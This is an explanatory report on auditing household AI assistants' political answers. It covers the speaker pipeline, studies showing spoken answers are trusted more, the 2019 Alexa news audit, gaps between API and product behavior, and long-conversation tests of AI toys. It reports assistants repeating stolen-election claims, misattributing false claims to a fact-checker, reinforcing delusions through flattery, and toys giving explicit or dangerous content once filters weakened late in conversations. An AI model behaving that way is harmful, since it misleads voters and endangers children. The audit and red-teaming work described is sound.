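# Auditing the political behavior of household AI assistants across countries

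## What is a household assistant, and what does it mean to audit its political behavior?

A household assistant is software that converses by voice through a device in the home, such as a smart speaker, a smart display, a television or a toy. Well-known examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Alice, which is made by the Russian technology company Yandex. For years people used these assistants for simple tasks. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019), in *Snapshot Paper*, cited a Reuters Institute report in which music was the main use for 84% of British users. The Centre also judged that the assistants of the time could not converse intelligently about politics.

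Large language models, which compose an answer instead of looking one up, have largely removed that limit. Up to three companies can now contribute to an answer: the maker of the device, the developer of the underlying language model, and the provider, which runs the assistant and adds its own instructions, filters and sources. Sometimes one company fills all three roles. The answer to a political question may also vary with the user, the language and the country, and outsiders cannot inspect the assistant to find out why. They can only audit it, by questioning it systematically and recording its answers.

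### The products in late 2026

Amazon has released Alexa+, its language-model version of Alexa, country by country. Canadians had early access from autumn 2025 and general access from June 2026 (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). In Germany, early access began in May 2026 for people who bought a new Echo speaker or signed up for an invitation (ifun.de, 2026, *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland*). India followed in September (GadgetBond, 2026, *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India*) and Japan on 29 October (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*). Amazon (2026) says that hundreds of millions of customers use "the new Alexa experiences". They no longer need a speaker, because Alexa+ is also available on tablets, in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

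These dates matter to an auditor because, in the summer of 2026, a speaker in Berlin had a trial release and one in Toronto had a general release. A difference between their answers might have had nothing to do with German or Canadian politics.

Google put its Gemini model into a new Home Speaker, which went on sale in Japan on 25 June (ケータイ Watch, *Gemini搭載「Google Home スピーカー」発表、6月25日発売で1万6800円*, 2026). In October, Apple presented a new Apple TV 4K, a small speaker called the HomePod mini 2, and HomeView, a $299 display with a seven-inch screen, due on 13 November. *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the upgraded assistant, Siri AI, relies on Google's Gemini and comes to HomeView and the Apple TV as a beta version. The HomePod mini 2 was due on 30 October without Siri AI, which Apple promised to add in a later update (MacRumors, *Apple Says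 HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away*, 2026). A family that bought both the speaker and the display in November could therefore have asked them the same question and got answers from different software.

In Russia, Alice plays the role that Alexa plays in other countries. The newest household assistants are toys. Chinese manufacturers now sell dolls and plush animals that use a language model to answer children's open questions. Researchers have asked both Alice and these toys political questions.

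### One question on its way through the device

Suppose someone in a kitchen says the wake word and asks, "who won the election?"

Until it detects the wake word, a speaker keeps only the last few seconds of sound in a buffer and scans them for that word. It then starts recording and streams the audio to the provider's data centers, which do nearly all the processing in the design that *Snapshot Paper* describes. Among newer products, Alexa+ lets German users keep talking without repeating the wake word, and Amazon's latest Echo Dot has a chip that detects conversation better and filters out background noise. If a speaker fails to detect that someone is addressing it, it stays silent, and a careless auditor could log that silence as a refusal.

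Speech recognition then converts the sound into text. An error at this step changes the question, so a misheard surname can lead the rest of the system to look up the wrong candidate or find none. The same question may be transcribed correctly in one household and incorrectly in another. Natale and Cooke (2020), in *Browsing with Alexa*, noted that transcription usually works less well for people speaking a second language, and that developers have less data for the languages of small communities.

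The text still doesn't specify which election the user means. A component called the dialogue manager estimates what the user wants, partly from context such as the device's location, so the most likely reading is a Canadian election in Toronto and a German one in Munich. The provider writes the rules for this estimate. It also controls the next step, choosing how the assistant will get its answer, and probably has the most freedom there.

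Household assistants produce replies in three main ways. A scripted reply is text that employees wrote in advance, such as a fixed sentence that refers all election questions to an official website. A retrieved reply is a passage that the system takes from a web page, an encyclopedia or a news service and reads aloud. A generated reply is new text from a language model, which often draws on search results it has just received. Systems can mix the three, and some pass a question on to another company's app.

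Older assistants relied on scripts and retrieval. When asked for information, they often read out a single result, frequently from Wikipedia, as Natale and Cooke observed of Google Assistant. With retrieval, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of source. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, noted that Alexa used Microsoft's search engine Bing, and that a *New York Times* comparison of searches for conspiracy theories had found more untrustworthy websites on Bing than on Google.

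*Evaluating Voice Assistants' Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination in Portuguese*, a 2022 test in Brazil, suggests how much such choices can matter. It compared five older assistants by asking them the same questions and scoring the credibility of their answers. Google Assistant scored 73.3%, Siri 64.4%, Samsung's Bixby 17.8%, Alexa 11.1% and Microsoft's Cortana 6.7%. The topic was medical, but the mechanism isn't specific to vaccines.

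A generated answer can't be traced to a single page. The developer shapes the model in training by selecting texts and rewarding certain answers. The provider then adds instructions, which the user never sees, about tone, subjects to avoid and sources to prefer. A lopsided answer from Apple's HomeView could come from Google's training or Apple's instructions, and the listener can't hear which. The old Siri handed hard questions to ChatGPT or another service, but an analyst told Herrera that the new one answers them directly. A language model may also word its answer differently each time, so a single recording is weak evidence of what it usually produces.

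Filters can check the question, the draft reply or both before the answer leaves the data center, and can replace the reply with a refusal. An outside tester will find it hard to tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the assistant had none to give. *Evaluating Smart Assistant Responses for Accuracy and Misinformation Regarding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* tested four older assistants in 2020. Google Assistant answered none of the queries, and the researchers dropped it from their analysis. The test could not show whether Google had blocked the topic or the system had found nothing to read out. The other three assistants' answers were much easier to trace because they were reading out other people's work. Of their 103 usable answers, 82 contained material published by an organization, such as a clinic or a government agency, and another 20 contained material by an individual.

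A local rule can affect almost any of these points. If a law forbids a claim, requires approved sources or restricts election coverage near polling day, the provider can comply by editing a script, removing a source, changing the model's instructions or adding a term to a filter. The developer of the underlying model may have already trained it to comply, and then the provider may not know that a rule affects the assistant's answers.

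Finally, speech synthesis turns the text into audio. Links, dates and the names of sources are lost at this stage unless the provider has them read aloud or shown on a screen. In the Brazilian test, Alexa gave no dates for any of its answers, which would be a serious omission in an answer to "who won the election?"

### What an audit can observe

An audit is a systematic test of a system's behavior. The auditor plans the inputs, records the outputs and compares them, normally without access to the model, the code or the instructions. Planning separates an audit from an anecdote. An auditor can tell whether a smart speaker treats two candidates alike by asking about both many times in identical words, whereas a journalist who asks about one candidate once learns only how it answered that day.

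An assistant's political behavior is how it handles political questions. It may answer or refuse, draw on one source and ignore another, frame a dispute in one side's terms, endorse a party, or repeat a false claim. Slant, the degree to which an answer favors one side, is only part of this, because an assistant with no slant can still name the wrong winner of an election.

"Values" is harder to define. People have values when they hold some things to be good and act accordingly. For an assistant, an audit can show at most that its answers to many questions consistently give more weight to one consideration than to another, such as public order over the right to protest. Recordings of those answers provide no evidence about whether anything in the system corresponds to a conviction.

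Suppose a speaker refuses to list reasons to vote for one candidate and then lists several for the rival. The recordings establish the difference, and repetition shows how stable it is, but the cause remains unknown. A filter might contain only one of the names, an employee might have updated the script for one candidate but not the other, the training data might favor one candidate, or the system might have misheard a name. An auditor can rule out some of these causes. For example, Google and Amazon let users review their past voice interactions, according to *Snapshot Paper*, and that history may reveal a mishearing. But asking the assistant for its own opinion would not help, because the same system would produce the reply, using the same instructions and filters.

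The user gets the same lopsided answer whether it comes from a script or from the underlying model, so the origin hardly matters to them. It matters a great deal for fixing the problem, because a provider can presumably rewrite a script in an afternoon but cannot retrain another company's model.

### Three difficulties of the home

A household assistant may tailor its answers to the user. Alexa+ stores preferences, routines and family details, and carries a conversation from one device to the next. Apple says that HomeView recognizes users by their faces and adapts to them. These features are meant for things like playlists and calendars, but stored details such as a family's place of worship or favorite news program could also affect political answers. An auditor who uses a new account may therefore record answers that no actual family receives. It is just as easy to mistake chance differences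 between two users' answers for personalization.

The answer may also depend on the user's country, which a system can infer from the hardware version, account region, language setting, stated address or network address. These country markers can conflict, as when a German-speaking family in Canada keeps its old account. Amazon advertises that the German Alexa+ understands the regional words for a bread roll (*Semmeln*, *Schrippen*, *Brötchen*) and can respond to cultural peculiarities. Understanding regional words for bread rolls is plainly a service to the customer, but only a test in several countries could show how far the same adaptation extends to contested history or disputed borders.

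A search engine shows a page of results, but a household assistant reads out only one because listening to several would take too long. Natale and Cooke therefore treat this restriction as a property of voice as a medium, not merely a design choice. The user does not learn which results the system passed over, and often does not learn where the answer came from. A 2019 audit of Alexa's news answers could not establish a source for most of them. This is more troubling because experimental evidence suggests that listeners respond with less suspicion, not more.

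### Why a spoken answer is hard to doubt

The main experiments come from Sonja Utz's group at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen. Gaiser and Utz recruited 399 people in Germany and told them they would see or hear results from a new product called Yoursearch. Half the participants read short search-engine snippets, and the other half heard the same text in a voice the researchers made with Alexa's own tools. Everyone got six answers, which covered health risks, plain facts such as the number of bones in the body, and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Three of the six contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf, and each answer cited a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

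The spoken version scored 5.66 on average and the written version 5.44. A second experiment with 398 new participants gave 5.75 and 5.54. The gap is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it appeared twice, and the researchers had registered the second experiment in advance as a replication. The results for false answers are more worrying:

| Mean credibility (1 to 7) | Accurate answer | False answer | Drop |
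|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 1, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Errors lowered the ratings of spoken answers roughly half to two thirds as much as those of written ones. In the first experiment, a missing source made almost no difference to listeners, who gave 5.79 to answers without a source and 5.80 to answers with a reputable one, while readers gave 5.37 and 5.65. In the second experiment, a missing source made little difference to either group. The evidence that listeners forgive a missing source is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that readers are stricter about it is mixed. The paper does not describe the gender, age or accent of the voice, any of which might affect the ratings.

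*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein, Utz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the voice or the conversational form of an assistant affects how well people judge its answers. In two experiments with 1,222 people, participants read a static encyclopedia entry, watched ChatGPT type out the same text, or listened to Alexa speak it. The flawed versions included contradictions that people could catch without prior knowledge, such as the advice to make loud noises near a wolf in order to go unnoticed. In both experiments, people who listened were worse at telling accurate from flawed answers than people who read the static entry. People who watched the typed chat did better than listeners in the first experiment and about as badly in the second, so both the voice and the conversational form probably play a part.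 Removing the brand names made no difference.

Utz offers two explanations. People carry over a habit from ordinary conversation, where they assume the other person is telling the truth, and speech is harder to check because listeners can't reread it. Functions that let users verify an answer may help, but Gaiser, who defended a dissertation on the subject in March 2026, cautions in IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) that these work only if people use them. General wariness does not seem to be enough. Participants in the study by Anderl and colleagues rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy overall than either kind of conversational agent, but still found the agents' answers more credible.

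The participants listened to recordings rather than talking to a device. Anderl and colleagues expect real conversation to strengthen the conversational part of the effect, which is plausible but untested here. The recordings also contained no political claims, and a committed partisan may well object to a voice that praises the other side. The greater concern is more likely someone with little interest in the subject who asks in passing who is running for the county council. In the first German experiment, listeners and readers differed most over missing sources when they had little interest in the subject, although the second experiment did not confirm this.

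## How can a researcher question a device that only listens and speaks?

A researcher can audit a smart speaker by asking it a question, writing down the reply and repeating this a thousand times. In 2019 there was no quicker way to audit Alexa, because Amazon offered no programming interface that would let software send it questions as text. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, therefore had a computer speak the questions aloud. Their procedure is still a good template for an audit by voice. Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa, but their figures show how many of a researcher's questions can fail to produce a usable answer.

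### The Alexa audit of 2019

The two researchers, at Northwestern University, wanted questions that ordinary people might ask. They took 144 topics from a week of Google's daily lists of trending searches and paid 111 online workers to write how they would ask Alexa about them. Most of the 2,160 resulting phrasings fitted only one topic ("Is Tommy Lee currently married?"), so the researchers kept the four most common ones that would fit almost any topic: "What happened to...?", "What is going on with...?", "Can you tell me about...?" and "What is new with...?"

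The audit ran for two weeks from 28 October 2019. At five each afternoon the researchers downloaded the 20 topics then trending in the United States and put each into all four phrasings. They chose the prepositions by hand, because in a pilot Alexa had often failed on questions like "What is going on Indiana?" Between six and nine in the evening, Amazon's speech synthesis software read the questions aloud to an Echo Plus speaker in a quiet room, and Amazon's transcription software turned the replies into text.

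The researchers took several precautions to stop one question from affecting the next. They left the speaker on its factory settings, shuffled the questions and waited a minute between them. They also let every answer play to the end, since the system might treat an interruption as a sign that the user was dissatisfied. They did not examine the effect of the speaker's location, and they could not rule out that Amazon was testing different versions of Alexa on different customers.

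The researchers then coded the answers for relevance, accuracy and timeliness. An answer was relevant if it was about the subject of the question. When asked about the Raiders, meaning the football team, Alexa described the 1960s rock band Paul Revere and the Raiders, which was irrelevant. A relevant answer was accurate if it was true at the time or had been true earlier, and timely if no newer information had replaced it. When asked what was going on with the impeachment, Alexa read a Wikipedia passage about impeachments since George Washington. The House of Representatives was investigating Donald Trump that week, so the researchers coded the passage as untimely.

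One of the two authors did the coding, and both then discussed it until they agreed. The paper therefore does not measure how often two people coding separately would have disagreed. This omission is tolerable when coders are deciding whether an answer concerns a football team, but it would be a serious gap in a study of slant.

### Half the questions produced nothing useful

The researchers played 1,112 questions, or 278 topics in four phrasings each. At every stage some dropped out.

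| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played to the speaker | 1,112 | | 100% |
| Alexa responded | 1,024 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Alexa "understood" the topic | 777 | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| The answer was relevant | 556 | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| The answer was also timely | 522 | 93.9% | 46.9% |

All but three of Alexa's 556 relevant answers were accurate. A headline could correctly have said that more than 99% of its relevant answers were accurate, even though only about half of the questions got a relevant answer.

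Lost questions are a bigger problem for a political audit because its basic tool is the mirrored prompt, a pair of questions that differ only in the side, person or country named. A pair is usable only if neither question is lost. If each question has a 50% chance of being lost and the losses are independent, only a quarter of the pairs are usable, so a researcher who wants 100 complete pairs needs to plan about 400. If the two questions in a pair tend to be lost together, 200 might be enough. Newer assistants presumably lose fewer questions, but an auditor should measure the loss rate in a pilot before deciding how many questions to ask.

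The least reliable part of the calculation is deciding which questions Alexa "understood". Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos did not have Alexa's record of what it had heard, so they mostly inferred it by running their synthetic questions through Amazon's transcription software and checking whether the topic was transcribed correctly. In an earlier test on the 144 topics, spoken without a surrounding sentence, the software got 77.1% right, very close to the 75.9% in the main audit. Both figures may reflect the transcription software's performance more than Alexa's. The researchers also counted a question as understood if Alexa repeated the topic in its reply, which catches some of the errors.

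The result seems to depend a good deal on this screen. *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, a 2020 conference paper by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, reports an earlier version of the study that used the same 1,024 responses without the screen. It counted about 717 of them as relevant, while the version published a year later counted 556. An assistant that gives a relevant answer has presumably recognized the question, so the screen may have removed some good answers. The later version may also have used a stricter definition of relevance. Alexa gave a relevant answer to 64% of all questions on the earlier count and 50% on the later one, and the true figure is probably somewhere in that range.

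### Wording, subject and source

The wording of a question strongly affected whether Alexa gave a relevant answer. Among questions that Alexa had understood, "Can you tell me about...?" got a relevant answer 80.1% of the time, "What happened...?" 78.0%, "What is going on...?" 66.5% and "What is new...?" 61.5%. Alexa understood all four phrasings about equally often (75.0% to 76.7%), so recognition can't explain the difference. It was better at finding settled facts than news. For example, it could answer two of the four questions about Jeff Sessions, a former US attorney general, from his Wikipedia article, but it found nothing for the two about the latest developments.

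A careless political audit could mistake the effect of question wording for bias. If a researcher asked "Can you tell me about" one candidate and "What is new with" the other, the wording alone could produce a gap of almost 19 points between them.

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos also compared hard news, which they define as politically relevant information with broad effects on society, with soft news about things like sports and celebrities. Alexa's responses were relevant for 41.0% of the hard-news questions it responded to and 56.9% of the soft-news ones. Both shares are lower than the 71.6% in the table because they include questions Alexa misheard. The gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers asked about each topic in four ways, so the 166 hard-news responses cover only roughly 45 topics. The hard-news group also includes business and disasters.

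Alexa could report that the Packers were beating the Panthers 24–16 with 19 seconds left, most likely because sports scores arrive in a structured, constantly updated form, while news of an impeachment inquiry does not. The gap should therefore not be read as reluctance to discuss politics. An assistant that searches the web before answering may have closed much of it since, and repeating the 2019 questions would be an easy way to find out.

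The researchers could not identify a source for 60.4% of the answers. Wikipedia supplied 18.6%. News organizations supplied 1.4%, all of it from Reuters or the *Washington Post*, although every question concerned something in the news. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos suggest that assistants could reveal their sources when a user asks, "Alexa, how do you know that?" An auditor could add this as a standard second question. With a language model, though, the reply is also generated, so the auditor still has to check that the source it names exists and contains the claim.

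### Telling a mishearing from a refusal

A speaker may fail to answer a political question even when the provider has not blocked the topic. The 2019 audit separated silence, where the speaker did not acknowledge the question, from "no information" replies such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about that". Transcription errors accounted for 33 of the 88 silences, and the other 55 remain unexplained. Of the questions the speaker understood, 12.4% ended in an apology. None of these topics was forbidden, and all were trending on Google that day.

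The first thing to check is therefore what the device heard, either in the account's voice history or, on some devices, on a screen. A screen helped when the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small robot called Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained how players of the game perform a taunting dance. This happened to several researchers, including when the user's age was set to five, and to one who had already trained the robot to recognize his voice. Without the screen, they might have reported that the toy brings up violent games unprompted.

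Without a transcript, an auditor can use control questions to help distinguish a refusal from a mishearing. If a device gives reasons to vote for one candidate but apologizes when asked about the rival, the auditor can ask how old each of them is. Correct answers for both show that the device can recognize both names, which makes a mishearing less likely. The auditor can also repeat the original question in a different voice, which often fixes a mishearing but shouldn't change a refusal. Replaying the same recording is a poor test because the device may mishear it the same way every time.

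An audit should also report how often the device misheard each candidate's name, next to the comparison of the answers, rather than silently dropping the misheard questions. In the 2019 transcription check, three quarters of the errors involved slang or nicknames, such as "Yeezy", which became "Easy". The name of a baseball player, Dustin May, became "Just in May", and candidates have unusual names too. If a speaker recognized one candidate's name 95 times in 100 and the rival's 60 times, but treated the two identically whenever it got the name right, an audit that kept only the recognized questions would find no difference. Voters would still find it much harder to learn about the rival.

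### What one voice hides

Every question in the 2019 audit came from the same synthetic voice, an American male one that Amazon calls Matthew. The researchers used one voice because a mixture of accents, volumes and distances from the microphone would have made phrasings harder to compare. They also checked whether the voice caused the transcription errors by having online workers listen to the recordings and rate the pronunciation from 1 to 3. The topics that the software got right averaged 2.85 and those it got wrong averaged 2.63, so people found even the failed ones mostly well pronounced.

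A clear synthetic voice in a silent room, played to a speaker from the company that made the voice, is probably close to the easiest test of Alexa's speech recognition. Real kitchens have background noise from taps and televisions, and the people in them don't all sound like the synthetic voice. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos cite work by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested speech systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found substantial racial disparities in all five. Another study they cite found that voice assistants served people with some regional accents worse than others, particularly people from developing countries. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos held the voice constant for this reason. An audit of political behavior across countries has more reason to vary it, because the people an assistant mishears most may include the immigrants and minorities whom an election campaign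 is about.

A speaker's voice can affect an assistant's answer in two ways, which an auditor needs to distinguish. The more familiar is a transcription error, which leads the system to answer a different question. If the language model receives only text, an accent can have little other effect, unless the assistant also uses the voice to identify a member of the household. The second way arises with models that process the sound itself instead of a transcript. These models have access to cues about the speaker's accent, sex and age, and could in principle answer the same words differently depending on who says them.

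One experiment could test both. An auditor would record 20 political questions in six voices that differ in accent, sex and age, and play each recording five times. That makes 600 questions, or about eight evenings at the 2019 pace of 80 an evening. The auditor would first compare how often the transcript is wrong for each voice. Then, using only the questions with a perfect transcript, the auditor would check whether the answers differ more between voices than between repeats in the same voice. Such a difference would be more disturbing than transcription errors, because the family would have no way of noticing it, while a bad transcript tends to produce an answer that is obviously off the subject.

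### Asking the model instead of the device

Questioning a speaker aloud can take an auditor eight evenings in a quiet room. Many developers of language models sell access through a programming interface, which lets a researcher send thousands of typed questions overnight, with no wake word and no mishearing. Most published tests of language models work this way. But households use the finished product, which can behave differently from the model reached through the interface.

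Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the programming interface and the public websites. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and sent each question through both routes within seconds, so that no update could occur in between. Averaged over nine benchmarks, scores were 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the programming interface. Answers on the websites were also slightly less consistent, with two attempts at the same question agreeing 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the programming interface.

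The average difference is 3.4 points, but some gaps are much larger. One benchmark presents a personal conflict twice, with the moral roles reversed, and checks whether the model sides with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on it as a product than through the programming interface. On a benchmark of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the programming interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%), so an auditor who used only the programming interface would have recommended the wrong model for website users.

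Wang and colleagues then tried to make the programming interface imitate the product. For five of the seven systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the provider's hidden instructions. This brought the consistency close to the website's, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average counts gaps in either direction, which is why it is larger than 3.4.) Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably help either. Part of the gap may come from comparing two slightly different models, because the companies do not disclose exactly which version answers on their websites, and an auditor would face the same problem.

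Longer conversations can produce much bigger differences between a product and its programming interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns at a time, while a second language model played a user who was sliding into conspiracy theories or delusions. The team ran the same 14 scenarios through the programming interface and graded every reply for behaviors such as flattery, pushback and reinforcing a delusion. With GPT-4o, the programming interface produced nearly twice as much bad behavior as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and ChatGPT behaved somewhat worse than the programming interface.

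The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the main measure). But the reversal means an auditor can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could if products were always a little more careful than the bare model. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models scored as less hostile on psychological questionnaires through the programming interface than through the product, although one might expect the product to have stricter filters. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, notes that earlier studies also found differences in which sources ChatGPT selects and how varied they are, which may be the most relevant difference for an audit of political answers.

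These comparisons all involved typed chatbots rather than smart speakers. The gap is likely to be at least as wide for household assistants. OpenAI controls both ChatGPT and the model behind it, but testing Gemini through Google's programming interface would miss everything Apple added for HomeView.

The programming interface is still useful for tracing the cause of a political tilt, because it lets the auditor put the same questions directly to the speaker's underlying model. If the speaker praises one party more than another and the model does not, the cause is more likely to be the provider's instructions, filters or sources. If both show the same tilt, the model's training is the more likely cause. Neither result is proof, since the speaker may run a different version of the model, but a provider would find either harder to dismiss than a recording alone.

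### A text window onto the same assistant

Alexa+ users can now also type their questions at alexa.com, which Amazon opened to early-access users in Germany in November 2026. Typed questions go to Amazon's own assistant on the same account, so the instructions and filters that the bare model lacks should mostly be present. Typing also avoids speech recognition, which caused the largest single loss in the 2019 audit. The researcher gets exact text to score, and possibly links to sources that a speaker would not read aloud.

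The website isn't quite the same as the device, though. A provider might tell its model to keep spoken answers short, and a shorter answer to a political question has to leave something out. So an auditor should first check how closely typed answers match spoken ones. As a first test, the auditor can spend an evening asking the speaker 40 political questions and typing the same 40 into the website twice. Some answers will differ between the two typed rounds by chance. If typed and spoken answers differ no more than that, the auditor can do most of the work by text and use the speaker for spot checks. If they differ more, for example because the speaker refuses more often, the auditor has to run the audit by voice.

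Researchers can ask questions faster by text than by voice, but providers limit how many they can ask. Wang and colleagues have released a tool for questioning chatbots through their websites. They kept to 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits, which is about twice the pace of the 2019 audit. Researchers who type their questions also can't measure how the assistant treats different voices or how often it mishears a candidate's name.

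### What a single question misses

The 2019 audit treated every question as a separate conversation. This suited the old Alexa, which mostly answered one request at a time. People talk to newer assistants and toys for much longer, and filters that work at the beginning of a conversation can fail later.

Long conversations can reveal failures that single questions miss, as Murray and colleagues at PIRG showed in 2025 with three toys: Miko 3, a stuffed rocket called Grok (from the company Curio, unrelated to xAI's model) and a teddy bear called Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. (A fourth toy could not stay online long enough for the team to test it.) When the researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge the question or send the user to an adult. The team then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Grok kept to its limits, but Kumma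 discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers had not mentioned. A test made up of single questions would have rated Kumma as only somewhat talkative. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

PIRG found the same problem a year later, when it tested seven toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the filters of two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less reliable as conversations continued. Both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous things around the house. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. Its maker, FoloToy, had temporarily suspended sales after the 2025 findings, so a bad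 result evidently can lead to a repair. Alilo's bunny had also failed PIRG's tests the year before, and the company's promised review had not fixed it.

These tests show what a toy can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so. The researchers pressed the toys, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media, found 27% of responses from AI toys unsuitable for children. That figure also depends heavily on the testers' questions, and gentler ones would have lowered it.

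PIRG did not set out to measure political slant, but one of its exchanges about religion is useful for planning questions about politics. When a researcher asked Miko 3 whether God is real, the robot passed the question to a human. When the researcher said, "I don't believe in God," it replied that everyone has their own beliefs and asked what the researcher believed in. A device may respond to a statement even if it deflects a question on the same topic, and people often bring up politics by remarking on the news, so an audit should include some remarks.

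Before planning long conversations, a researcher needs to know whether the device remembers earlier turns. A PIRG researcher told Miko 3 that his favorite color was blue, then asked what it was, and the robot couldn't answer. In its ordinary mode it treated each request as the first, which limited how far a conversation could drift. Alexa+, by contrast, carries conversations from one device to another, so the one-minute pause used in 2019 no longer guarantees a fresh start. An auditor may have to clear the history or use a new account.

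To measure drift in political answers, a researcher could ask the same question at the first, tenth and twentieth turns of a scripted conversation. Averaging over the whole conversation can hide the pattern. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when a user in trouble would need it more. A fixed script gives every device the same words, but it sounds odd once the assistant says something unexpected. A simulated user, like the one Kirgis and colleagues used, can react to the assistant, but then every conversation is different, and a difference between two assistants may come from what the simulated user said. Running a few conversations of each kind seems a sensible compromise.

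Answers also change over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those of an earlier benchmark, run in August with the same prompts and programming interface. The model had shown roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but in October the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor, although the model's name had not changed.

A test can be hard to repeat if the toy is withdrawn from sale. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the products that a watchdog report had flagged in November 2026. By 3 December, Amazon was removing many more AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). Buying a spare toy helps only a little, because the language model runs on a company's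 servers, and the company can change it or switch it off. The recordings may be all that remains, so an auditor should keep the original audio and note the date, the account settings and any version number the device displays.

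## How are political answers scored, and what have tests of Alexa found?

An auditor has to decide in advance what to score, because two people can hear the same answer from a smart speaker and disagree about whether it was biased if one checks the facts and the other counts compliments. Alexa's known political failures are a good guide to that choice, since each shows up clearly on one measure and could have been missed on others. Journalists, fact-checkers and irritated customers found nearly all of these failures, so the cases show what can go wrong but are poor evidence of how often it does.

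### Where the answer came from

In autumn 2023, reporters asked Alexa about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, which Joe Biden had won. Alexa called the election "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud" and cited Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives. It cited Substack, a newsletter service, in another answer about irregularities in big cities. Alexa also told the reporters that Donald Trump had won Pennsylvania and attributed the claim to "an Alexa answers contributor", apparently a customer who had written an answer for Amazon's crowdsourcing program. According to the Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023), Google Home and Siri pointed to sources that disputed the fraud claims.

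This was a failure of provenance, meaning the source of a spoken answer and whether the device names it. Alexa named its sources, so the reporters could see what had gone wrong. The wording of the question mattered a great deal, and an auditor who asked only the obvious question would have missed the problem. When the reporters asked who won in 2020, Alexa said Biden and cited Reuters. When they asked whether the results were fraudulent, it said there was no evidence of widespread fraud and cited CNN.

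Amazon replied that these were errors, which Alexa had delivered "a small number of times", and said it had fixed them quickly. It declined to explain why Alexa took election answers from unvetted sources. (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.) Two British members of Parliament had already complained, in the Independent's *Alexa is repeating antisemitism and conspiracy theories*, that Alexa answered questions about Jews with quotations from antisemitic websites.

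An assistant can also answer from a reputable source that doesn't apply where the listener lives. Before the 2020 US election, a reporter in New York for the technology site VentureBeat asked three assistants 14 questions about voting. Alexa answered the ones about disabled voters and postal deadlines from official pages for Iowa and Texas. When asked whether one can vote twice, it read out British rules from Bournemouth University's website. A rater who checked only whether the source was reputable might have passed all three answers. An audit across countries needs a separate code for answers that are true in a different state or country.

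In 2024 Alexa gave false answers while citing a reliable source, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. A reader told the charity that Alexa had cited fullfact.org for the claim that a research facility in Alaska had generated the recent Northern Lights. Full Fact had published that claim in order to debunk it. When its staff tried other questions, Alexa cited Full Fact for the false claims that the prime minister was boycotting diplomatic relations with Israel, that members of Parliament can claim £50 for a breakfast, and that the boxer Mike Tyson had called for a boycott of Israel. It answered at least one question correctly, saying that Nurofen tablets contain no graphene oxide.

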